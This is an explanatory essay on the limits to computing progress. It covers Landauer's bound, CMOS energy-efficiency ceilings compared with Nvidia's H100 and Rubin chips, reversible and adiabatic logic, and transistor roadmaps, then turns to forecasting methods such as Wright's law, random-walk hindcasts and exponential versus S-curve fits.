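In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must turn a minimum amount of energy into heat. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), recounts how Rolf Landauer of IBM corrected this by showing that the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees its output knows its input. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an output of 0 could come from any of the three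 other input pairs. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so its earlier value is lost completely.

The minimum cost of erasure follows in four steps:

- Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
- Before erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. Its entropy falls by k ln 2.
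- The laws of motion never take two different states of a closed system to the same state, so the difference between 0 and 1 can't vanish. If no other part of the computer records it, it passes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, whose entropy rises by at least k ln 2.
- Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by k ln 2 takes kT ln 2 of heat.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Landauer published the result in 1961, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that experimenters confirmed it in 2012.

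Real chips use far more energy than this bound. They use CMOS, the standard technology that combines n-type and p-type transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that switching one CMOS gate takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times Landauer's bound. Sending a bit across the chip takes about 200 million times the bound.

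### Why practical switches need more

A switch that used only kT ln 2 would be useless, because heat makes electrons jump over energy barriers at random. The chance of a jump is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, so it is one half when E = kT ln 2. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities for an error every second. To keep expected errors below one a second, the designers need a barrier of at least kT × ln(1.5 × 10²⁰), or about 46 kT. That is 67 times Landauer's bound, and an ordinary circuit turns the energy it stores into heat when it switches.

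Wires use even more energy. A wire stores charge, so changing its voltage requires moving charge in or out. Capacitance per centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, because wires got closer together as they got thinner. Ho and colleagues infer that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor it switches. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that much wire takes CV² = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times the bound.

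### A ceiling for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how far CMOS could go by adding these two costs:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

The first term is for switching transistors and the second for charging wires. They considered operations on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation, so N is at least 30. The upper end of 3,000 allows for control circuits. The middle values below are halfway between the ends on a logarithmic scale.

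| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| N, transistors switched and wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| c, wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| L, length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| V, supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

With the middle values, transistors and wires use almost the same amount of energy, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges, and their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold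 improvement. Ho and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

Newer chips have closed little of this gap. Nvidia lists its 2026 Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip uses up to 2,300 watts. The table compares both chips with the same limit, in trillions of operations per joule.

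| Number format | Ceiling | H100 | Rubin | Room above H100 | Room above Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 207-fold | 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 410-fold | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | not supported | 15 | | 310-fold |

"About 200 times" is still a fair summary of the room for improvement. Counting the power of the whole rack, which Nvidia puts at a maximum of 227 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, adds almost 40% to that room. At 16 bits, efficiency rose only 1.2-fold in four years, because Nvidia focused on number formats with fewer bits.

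The estimate is probably optimistic because the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out memory. Reading one bit from separate memory now takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 4-bit number takes nearly 100,000 times as much energy as an operation at the ceiling. A chip could approach the ceiling only if memory improved enormously or the chip reused each number many thousands of times.

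Two of the assumptions also go well beyond current plans. Some engineers think practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts, for reasons related to the leakage that stopped voltages falling in the 2000s. The wire length of 190 nanometres corresponds to a gate pitch of 38 nanometres, almost exactly what imec plans for 2038. With 0.5 volts, 190 nanometres and the middle of every other range, energy per operation is nearly nine times higher, and the possible efficiency gain over the H100 falls from about 200-fold to about 23-fold. That is much closer to the further tenfold gain that Nvidia's Bill Dally projects.

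### How long the room would last

A 200-fold improvement is 7.6 doublings. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports the 40% rate, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries from 2026, still gives roughly the same figure. At that rate, conventional chips would reach the ceiling in ln 200 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that efficiency doubles only every three years. The last column below assumes that efficiency growth starts at 40% a year and that its logarithmic rate then shrinks by a twentieth each year.

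| Room left | Years at 40% a year | Years if doubling takes 3 years | Years if the rate shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| 200-fold | 16 | 23 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 21 | 30 | never |

If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, a twentyfold uncertainty about the ceiling would change the date chips reach it by only nine years. Changes in the growth rate matter more. If the rate shrank by a tenth each year, efficiency would level off after a 29-fold gain, far short of a ceiling 200 times today's level.

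The ceiling therefore means that exponential growth in the efficiency of conventional chips has to end, probably within a few decades, but we can't use it to predict when growth will slow. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Chips were still tens of thousands of times less efficient than the ceiling allows when this slowdown began.

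The efficiency ceiling will not soon stop progress in price-performance either. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If the chip were free, computation at its present efficiency would be 11 times cheaper. If efficiency also reached the ceiling, computation would be about 2,200 times cheaper, and further reductions would have to come from cheaper electricity.

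### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies to lost bits, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation without losing any. Such a computer can be built from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Sending the outputs through the same gate again restores the inputs.

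A reversible circuit has to keep its inputs and intermediate results, which take up memory. To free that memory without erasing information, the computer copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

The circuit must also recover the energy stored on its gates and wires. In a technique called adiabatic switching, it raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so that most of the charge flows back to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that the circuit can return the charge only if it also undoes the calculation that put it there. Losing a bit in such a circuit wastes about as much energy as an ordinary switching operation, which is far more than kT ln 2.

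*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) notes that reversible gates have no fundamental minimum energy loss, but switching them gradually to reduce the loss is slow. According to *RENESIS*, energy per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so halving the energy means running at half the speed. For a chip with the H100's price and power use, this would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but require a second $30,000 chip to do the same work. Running slower makes sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity, or where heat is the main obstacle, as in stacked processors.

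About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS chips. The best-known recent chip is Ice River, from the London start-up Vaire. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, reported the company's claim of a 50% energy saving in initial tests. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* later put the saving at around 30% compared with a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If these are ratios of normal to actual energy use, they mean savings of 44% and 29%, which would explain most of the difference between the 50% and 30% figures.

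A 30% saving equals about one year of improvement at 40% a year. Vaire's technology chief, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the chip's logic was deliberately simple. The next chip is meant to compete on speed and area as well as energy. Vaire's stated belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years goes far beyond this evidence. More modest work has produced *RENESIS*, a design tool that converts an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one and checks whether the recovered energy outweighs the extra circuitry. The approach suits repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, which should include the matrix multiplications in neural networks.

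Markov doubted that reversible logic would help conventional chips, because they lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that strengthen signals along them. This is a good objection to changing the logic alone, but it doesn't rule out larger savings, because an adiabatic circuit can also recover charge from its wires. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* suggests that the success of CMOS may also have held back its rivals.

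### Colder chips and better software

Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300. But an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a room at 300. Each joule the computer dissipates therefore requires 75 joules in total, which exactly cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones.

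Cooling could still help chips that are far above the bound. The leakage that prevents lower voltages shrinks as a chip gets colder. If voltage could fall in proportion to temperature, a chip at 77 kelvin would need about a fifteenth of the energy to charge its wires. Ideal refrigeration would multiply that energy by 3.9, so total energy use would fall by a factor of about 3.9. With a refrigerator a quarter as efficient as the ideal, it would fall by a factor of only 1.2. Markov describes superconducting circuits that worked at 4 kelvin with losses below the room-temperature bound, but they apparently couldn't be scaled up.

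Software improvements aren't bound by the ceiling either, since they reduce the number of operations a task needs, though many tasks have a proven minimum.

### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd calculated the limits that the laws of physics place on a computer of one kilogram and one litre, ignoring engineering obstacles. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If the whole kilogram were converted into energy (E = mc²), the computer could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits of memory.

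This computer would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that ordinary matter, with a bit stored on every atomic nucleus, could perform roughly 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Rubin performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. If performance grew 40% a year from there, computers would reach Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter in about 160 years and the ultimate laptop's in about 230. The comparison is loose, because Lloyd counted simpler operations. Still, even these limits, which no engineer could approach, would end exponential growth within a few centuries.

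### Limits that engineers got around

Markov argues that many supposed limits on computing are either too loose to matter or depend on assumptions that engineers can change. By the usual rule for how finely light can be focused, a laser with a wavelength of 193 nm shouldn't print features smaller than about 69 nm. Manufacturers still used such lasers from the 45 nm generation through the 14 nm generation, by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right and splitting dense patterns over several exposures. The switch to FinFETs got around another limit, the thickness of the gate's insulator.

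Experts have been too optimistic as well. An industry roadmap once projected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45 nm generation, but processors of that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Getting around a limit has also done more to keep progress going than to restore its earlier rate. FinFETs let transistors keep shrinking, but clock speeds never returned to exponential growth.

Markov did find one reasonably tight limit, on how much parallel hardware can speed up a calculation. Signals travel at a finite speed, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's clock. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach a number of circuits proportional to t², and each can perform at most t steps. Their combined work is therefore at most proportional to t³, so a calculation that takes T steps on one processor needs at least about the cube root of T steps in parallel, or the fourth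 root in a three-dimensional computer. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the minimum is 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Approaching the lower figure would require designers to keep adding layers and remove the heat from all of them.

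## Whether new concepts are needed

Engineers got past those earlier limits without changing the transistor's operating principle, in which an electric field opens or closes a path for current. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023) traces this principle to a 1926 design by Julius Lilienfeld. John Atalla and Dawon Kahng built the first MOSFET at Bell Labs in 1959. MOSFETs later overtook the older bipolar transistor, once engineers had fixed defects where the silicon meets its insulator. Transistor counts then doubled about every two years for decades without a new way of switching current.

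Exponential growth in the past therefore didn't depend on new principles. Whether new principles are needed now depends on what counts as new and on whether chips have to improve at the old rate or only have to keep improving.

### From the laboratory to the factory

Innovations can be graded by how far they have already been developed. A refinement improves a device already in production, for example by making a FinFET's fins taller. An adoption brings into production a device that has so far worked only in a laboratory, such as the CFET. A conceptual breakthrough is a principle or method that nobody has yet shown to work.

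Refining a chipmaking technology is much quicker than adopting a new one. Lithography with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) took nine years to get from a prototype machine in 2010 to production in 2019, according to Cadence. The high-NA version uses the same light with different optics, and its makers planned for it to take only three years, from 2023 to 2026. They seem to be roughly on schedule. *Decoding the chip roadmap, NVIDIA's expansion, and quantum devices*, from Always Be Curious, reported that in May 2026 ASML's chief executive expected the first commercial chips within months.

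If one starts the clock at the first laboratory demonstration, the delays are longer.

| Innovation | First demonstration | First production | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon | 1992 | 2003 | 11 |
| FinFET | about 1997 | 2011 | 14 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
| CFET | 2020 | about 2033 (planned) | 13 |

Engineers make strained silicon by pulling its atoms slightly apart so that electrons move through it more easily. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*, this makes electrons 70% more mobile and transistors 35% faster. The early dates in the table refer to strained transistors from Stanford, the first EUV images from the Japanese company NTT, a Toshiba transistor with its gate around a silicon pillar, and stacked transistors from Intel and imec. These dates depend on what counts as the same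 idea. For example, Hitachi had already put a gate over an upright strip of silicon in 1989, and counting from then, the FinFET took 22 years.

The four completed cases average 23 years. Sri Samavedam of imec gave a similar figure, telling IEEE Spectrum that the industry usually needs about 20 years to get from demonstration to manufacturing. He thought it safe to assume that laboratories had already demonstrated the transistors of 2047. In the same survey, which StatNano (2022) reproduces, Sayeef Salahuddin of Berkeley doubted that anyone had invented the transistor of 2047, though he thought its geometry was reasonably predictable. The cases in the table are all successes or expected successes, so they can't show how many demonstrated ideas never reach a factory.

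Imec's plans for the next 15 years don't call for any conceptual breakthroughs. Its 2026 roadmap runs to a node called A2 in about 2041, according to Always Be Curious. Nanosheets are already in production, and imec has built working CFETs. In 2024 it showed one with a contact on the back of the wafer, and in 2025 one whose upper and lower channels follow different directions in the silicon crystal. According to Semiconductor Digest, CFETs should last until at least A3, after which channels may have to become thinner than silicon allows. Materials one molecule thick, which have also worked in laboratories, could then replace silicon.

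But the known ideas have been arriving late. Imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* put the CFET towards the end of this decade, and it is now due around 2033. An earlier roadmap, reported by Bits&Chips, put A2 in 2036, five years sooner than the current one. In 2019 imec simulated a "2nm" node with a gate pitch of 42 nm and cells five tracks high, with 16 nm between tracks, which makes the cells 80 nm tall. The 2026 roadmap lists the same gate pitch and cell height for A7 in 2033.

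The CFET also does less for speed than for density. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (2026) describes simulations of a ring oscillator, a loop of 15 simple circuits whose frequency indicates how fast the transistors are. Just to match the speed of N2 as the cells shrink, designers need to reduce unwanted capacitance at A7, put an insulating wall between neighbouring devices at A5, and use the mixed crystal directions at A3, which raise current by up to 20%. Manufacturers also hesitate to change designs because new tools are expensive, so they want to know that a new transistor will last for several nodes.

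Some experts are more optimistic about density. Tsu-Jae King Liu, who helped develop the FinFET, told IEEE Spectrum that chips in 2047 could hold 10 trillion transistors per square centimetre. Nvidia's GB300 has about 13 billion per square centimetre, assuming that its two chips are about 800 square millimetres each. To reach King Liu's figure, density would have to double every 2.3 years, about three times as fast as imec plans.

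### Does another technology always take over?

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that exponential growth can outlive any one technology. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it exhausts its potential and another takes over. He counted five technologies so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

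Denning and Lewis put forward a more cautious version in 2017. They argued that chips, whole computers and the number of users all have to grow exponentially, because whichever grows slowest becomes a bottleneck. Companies keep growing by "technology jumping", that is, by moving to a new technology when the old one's S-curve starts to bend. They described the curve with the logistic equation:

dn/dt = a · n · (1 − n/N)

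Here n is the number of people who use the technology, N is the maximum n can reach, and a sets the speed. Dividing by n gives the relative growth rate, a(1 − n/N), which falls from the beginning and is half of a by the halfway point, where Denning and Lewis place the jump. So even companies that jump on time don't get a constant growth rate.

Over several technologies, the average growth rate is

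g = ln M / T

where M is the factor by which each technology improves performance before the next takes over, and T is the number of years between takeovers. If each brings a thousandfold gain in 20 years, performance doubles every two years. If the next one takes 30 years to bring the same gain, the doubling time becomes three years. A succession of S-curves is a good reason to expect further progress, but the rate stays constant only if ln M and T stay in proportion, and nothing in the argument makes them do so.

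Kurzweil did propose a mechanism. He assumed that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge W about how to build computers, and that knowledge grows with the total amount of computation in use:

V = c₁ · W and dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

N is now the amount spent on computers. The growth rate of V is c₁c₂N, so V grows exponentially at a constant rate if spending is steady and at an increasing rate if spending rises. Kurzweil made a mistake in solving this. The exponent in his final formula grows with t², so the growth rate rises by the same amount every year instead of exponentially.

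The larger problem is that the model doesn't fit history. By Moore's figures, chip revenue grew 14% a year for 35 years, or almost a hundredfold. If spending on computers rose similarly, the model implies that the growth rate should have risen by about as much. But Kurzweil's own doubling times imply that it only tripled over the whole century. The model doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find, though the rising research effort behind Moore's law suggests that they do.

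Nordhaus's data are also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies computation per dollar by about 10,000, but Nordhaus's average rates multiply it by only about 12. On Nordhaus's figures, calculators and relays contributed little to the exponential growth. The rate also fell between 1955 and 1985, when separate transistors and then integrated circuits became dominant.

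Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. By Epoch AI's estimate, $1,000 spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, or 3.2 × 10¹⁴ after allowing for inflation since 2001. Even the adjusted figure is only about one-sixtieth of his forecast. His curve passed that level in about 2018, so actual computing is some seven years behind it. By 2025 his curve was also rising 118% a year, while Epoch measured 49%. The comparison is loose because an 8-bit operation is not exactly what he meant by a calculation. Still, computing kept getting much cheaper, as he predicted, although the improvement did not keep accelerating as he expected.

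Four takeovers are a small sample. Even if each had the same independent chance of success, four successes out of four would be compatible with a chance as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Kurzweil also picked the technologies after they had succeeded, and the boundaries between them are flexible. He treated the whole era of integrated circuits as one technology, while Denning and Lewis counted the switch to multicore chips as a separate jump. In 2001 Kurzweil listed nanotubes and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing among the possible successors. None has displaced silicon in the 25 years since. Three-dimensional circuits are arriving, but as a way of arranging silicon transistors.

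A successor also has to beat an old technology that keeps getting better. VentureBeat's *Intel looks beyond CMOS to MESO* reports that in 2021 Intel first showed a working MESO device, which switches with magnetism and electron spin and might be 10 to 30 times as efficient as a transistor. If it takes the usual 20 years to reach factories, it will arrive in about 2041. Even if the efficiency of ordinary chips doubles only every three years, it will have improved about a hundredfold by then. To keep its lead, the new device would need to improve just as fast in the laboratory, without revenue from sales. A slowdown in silicon makes this easier and is the best argument for expecting another takeover. If ordinary chips improved by 10% a year, they would be only about seven times as efficient after 20 years.

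### The candidates

Some candidates replace only the silicon in the transistor's channel. Silicon slows electrons badly once the channel is less than about 5 nm thick, whereas materials such as molybdenum disulphide still work as a single layer. SemiAnalysis reports that Peking University used two such materials to make stacked transistors that took up 44% less area than a flat circuit and performed 8% better. These transistors are hard to make because good layers of the materials grow at more than 600 °C, usually on sapphire, and moving the layers to a silicon wafer leaves residue. SemiAnalysis calls the materials inevitable, but its article promotes a company that sells equipment for moving the layers. Under imec's plan, chipmakers would not need the materials before about 2040.

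Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, conduct very well, but a manufacturer would have to place millions of them in parallel. This is still very difficult after more than 30 years of research. *Nanoscale Makes a Power Play*, in Communications of the ACM, says both nanotubes and photonics have "largely stalled out" as ways to make circuits smaller.

Electrons move very easily in indium gallium arsenide because they behave as if they had little mass, but according to Cao and colleagues, that same property lets them tunnel straight from source to drain when the gate is shorter than about 20 nm. A new channel material also doesn't remove the minimum of 60 millivolts for each tenfold cut in leakage, because the electrons still have to climb over a barrier.

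Conventional transistors need at least 60 millivolts to cut their current tenfold at room temperature. Tunnelling transistors avoid that minimum because their electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it. If 30 millivolts were enough, a chip could run at half the voltage with the same leakage and use a quarter of the energy per switching operation. That would improve the measure that stalled in the 2000s, but a fourfold gain equals only about four years of growth at 40% a year. A group at MIT has built very small tunnelling transistors, but the p-type versions still perform worse than the n-type ones, and efficient logic circuits need both.

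Optical computing uses light, which carries data over a distance with little loss and can also multiply matrices. Its components can't easily be made much smaller than the wavelength of the light, around a micrometre, so they are far larger than transistors. Imec's 2026 plans use light for communication, as Tom's Hardware reports, and transistors for logic.

Analogue circuits can multiply and add by letting currents flow together in a wire, which suits neural networks, but they are sensitive to noise. If thermal noise sets the limit, each additional bit of precision takes about four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 would then take about 256 times the energy for an analogue calculation, but only about four times for a digital multiplication. The trend towards 4-bit numbers therefore helps analogue computing, but the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon still calculate digitally.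 Superconducting circuits save energy, but refrigeration uses up much of the saving.

Quantum computers offer the largest gains, but only for certain problems. The best-known quantum method for searching N possibilities takes about √N steps. If a quantum computer performed a thousand steps a second and a GPU checked a trillion possibilities a second, the quantum computer would be faster only if N were above 10¹⁸. At that size, the search would take either machine about 12 days. The advantage is much greater for factoring large numbers. Most everyday programs would gain nothing. The specialists IEEE Spectrum asked did not expect quantum computers to challenge the transistor by 2047, though as experts on transistors they may favour their own field. In 2026 imec made what it called the first quantum device printed with a high-NA machine. This is progress in manufacturing qubits, the basic units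 of quantum computers, but it is little help in predicting when quantum computers will be useful.

Nearly all of these candidates have worked in some form but have not yet been adopted. New principles may still be discovered, but the delays in the table suggest that one first demonstrated in 2027 would be unlikely to reach mass production before the late 2030s.

### New ideas in software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software would hold back the progress Kurzweil forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to write the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called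 the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated it turns out to be, so each further advance takes more work.

Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be that complicated, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. He also cited the 43,000-fold improvement in linear solvers as evidence that software improves exponentially, but Sherry and Thompson have since shown that this example is atypical.

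Neither side expected developers to build language models largely from scratch, without first understanding the brain. The complexity brake in neuroscience therefore hasn't stopped them. The brake is more convincing as a general claim about research. It is the same idea as a β above zero in Jones's equation, which slows progress without ending it.

Whether software advances through a few concepts or many small steps depends on the kind of software. Exact algorithms advance through a few concepts, and the average problem has had fewer than two improvements since its first algorithm. By contrast, the 53,000-fold gain in matrix multiplication came from eight changes that all used known techniques. Language models fall somewhere in between. The Transformer accounts for most of the measured gain from algorithms, while data and post-training may have improved in many smaller steps.

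The Transformer also shows how quickly a new idea can spread in software. Researchers published it in 2017, and developers were training major language models with it the following year because no one had to build a factory first. A software breakthrough can therefore raise the growth rate almost at once, but forecasters don't get the long warning that laboratory work gives them for transistors. Software developers also use up demonstrated ideas sooner than chipmakers do, so keeping the growth rate constant depends more on finding new ones.

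### What each kind of growth would take

To keep improving chips until about 2040, engineers need to refine and adopt existing ideas, but they don't need a conceptual breakthrough. Some of the planned devices will probably arrive late or fail. That would slow progress further, but progress would stop only if several failed together.

Under imec's plan, logic density in 2038 would be about 20 times lower than if it grew at its historical rate from 2026. If a technology that could fill this gap needs 20 years to go from the laboratory to production, it must have worked in a laboratory by 2018. If it needs only 11 years, as strained silicon did, it must work by 2027. Stacking whole layers of logic could fill part of the gap, but none of the candidates seems likely to fill the rest in time.

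Energy efficiency has more room to improve. If it improved by 40% a year, conventional chips would reach their ceiling about 16 years after the H100, or about nine on more cautious assumptions. Until then, physical limits don't require a new kind of computing. After that, operations per joule could keep growing exponentially only with one, such as reversible logic.

Better software could also make up for slower progress in chips, for people who care only about how many tasks they can finish. To replace a factor of 20 over twelve years, software would have to improve by 28% a year on top of its present rate, because the total already includes its present gains.

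## Forecasting from past rates

Forecasters often assume that a technology's past growth rate will continue. Researchers test this method by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

### Years or units produced

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the inflation-adjusted cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas, including these two:

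Moore's law, generalised: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright's law: cost = B · x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time the number of units ever produced doubles.

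Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined time with production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The choice among the remaining formulas hardly mattered, because errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The two laws performed alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production x grows at rate g while cost falls at rate m, both laws describe the same history, with w = m/g. In Moore's 2003 figures, the number of transistors shipped grew at 0.59 a year and their cost fell at 0.46, so w is about 0.78, and each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 42%.

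Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production slowed. If cumulative production grew only 20% a year, the cost of a transistor would fall 13% a year under Wright's law but keep falling 37% a year under Moore's. Past data give little help in choosing between the laws, because production of the technologies studied rarely fell much. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better, and when one law led to a large error, the other usually did too. A steady rate of improvement in the past may therefore have depended on steadily growing sales as well as growing research effort.

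### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model. If a flood raises prices by 30%, the forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't return to the old trend line.

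A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead should expect a squared error of

K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ arises because a new shock arrives every year and the shocks add up. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, since an error in the yearly rate is repeated in every year of the forecast. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K as well.

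Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, with thousands of hindcasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks come in runs, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well.

The table applies their corrected formula to their figures for computer hardware, and looks ten years beyond the end of each series.

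| Technology | Average fall in price per year | Standard deviation of yearly shocks (logarithmic) | Expected gain in ten years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 148-fold | 16 to 1,400 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 90-fold | 2.5 to 3,200 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 330-fold | 12 to 8,800 |

Every interval lies above 1, so under this model ten years without progress would be very unlikely. But the intervals are wide, even though the model assumes a constant underlying rate.

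Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved when they used more years of past data, up to 16, which gives some support to the assumption that the drift is constant. More than 11 years ahead, however, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

The selection of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop. The hindcasts are therefore good evidence about technologies that kept improving, but not about how often an improving technology stalls.

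### Exponential or S-curve?

In the logistic equation that Denning and Lewis used, growth slows as a technology approaches a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that this equation differs from exponential growth only by a term that starts very small. At 1% of the ceiling, the term lowers the growth rate by 1%. The table uses a growth rate of 0.4, about the rate for the price-performance of AI chips, and a ceiling 100 times the starting level.

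| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 55 | 36 |
| 15 | 403 | 80 |
| 20 | 2,981 | 97 |

After five years the S-curve is 6% below the exponential, a gap much smaller than a typical yearly shock to the price of transistors. After fifteen years it is 80% below. An exponential's good fit to early data is therefore no evidence against a ceiling. It also doesn't rule out faster than exponential growth, which can look exponential at first too.

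A dispute about AI shows how much the choice of curve can matter. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same models and found that growth had already passed its steepest point, in June 2025. The average squared error of their curve was 27, compared with 340 for METR's.

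This comparison favours the S-curve unfairly. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise errors in task length itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra constant to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two models minimise different errors, and say that data alone can't rule out either view.

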